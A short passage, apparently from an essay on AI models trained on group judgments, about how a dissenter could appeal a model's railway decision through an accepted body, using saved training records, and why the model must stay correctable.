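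A model trained by a group has a similar problem. If Ben could change the model whenever he disagreed, Ana could change it back. So corrections would have to go through a body that the judges accept, and Ben would need a way to bring his complaint to it.

Ben would also need evidence, and a distilled model may leave no record of how it reached its answer. Developers would therefore have to save the subquestions, individual votes and combined conclusions used in training. Ben could then show, for example, that a majority accepted each claim about the railway but most judges opposed building it. The body could respond by adding an exception, retraining the model or asking the judges to vote on the whole question.

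Because the city has to make one decision, Ben may lose his appeal even though everyone has treated him fairly. He can still ask for a record of his dissent and a chance to reopen the question when new evidence appears. That chance is useful only if the model, and any later models that learn from it, can still be corrected.
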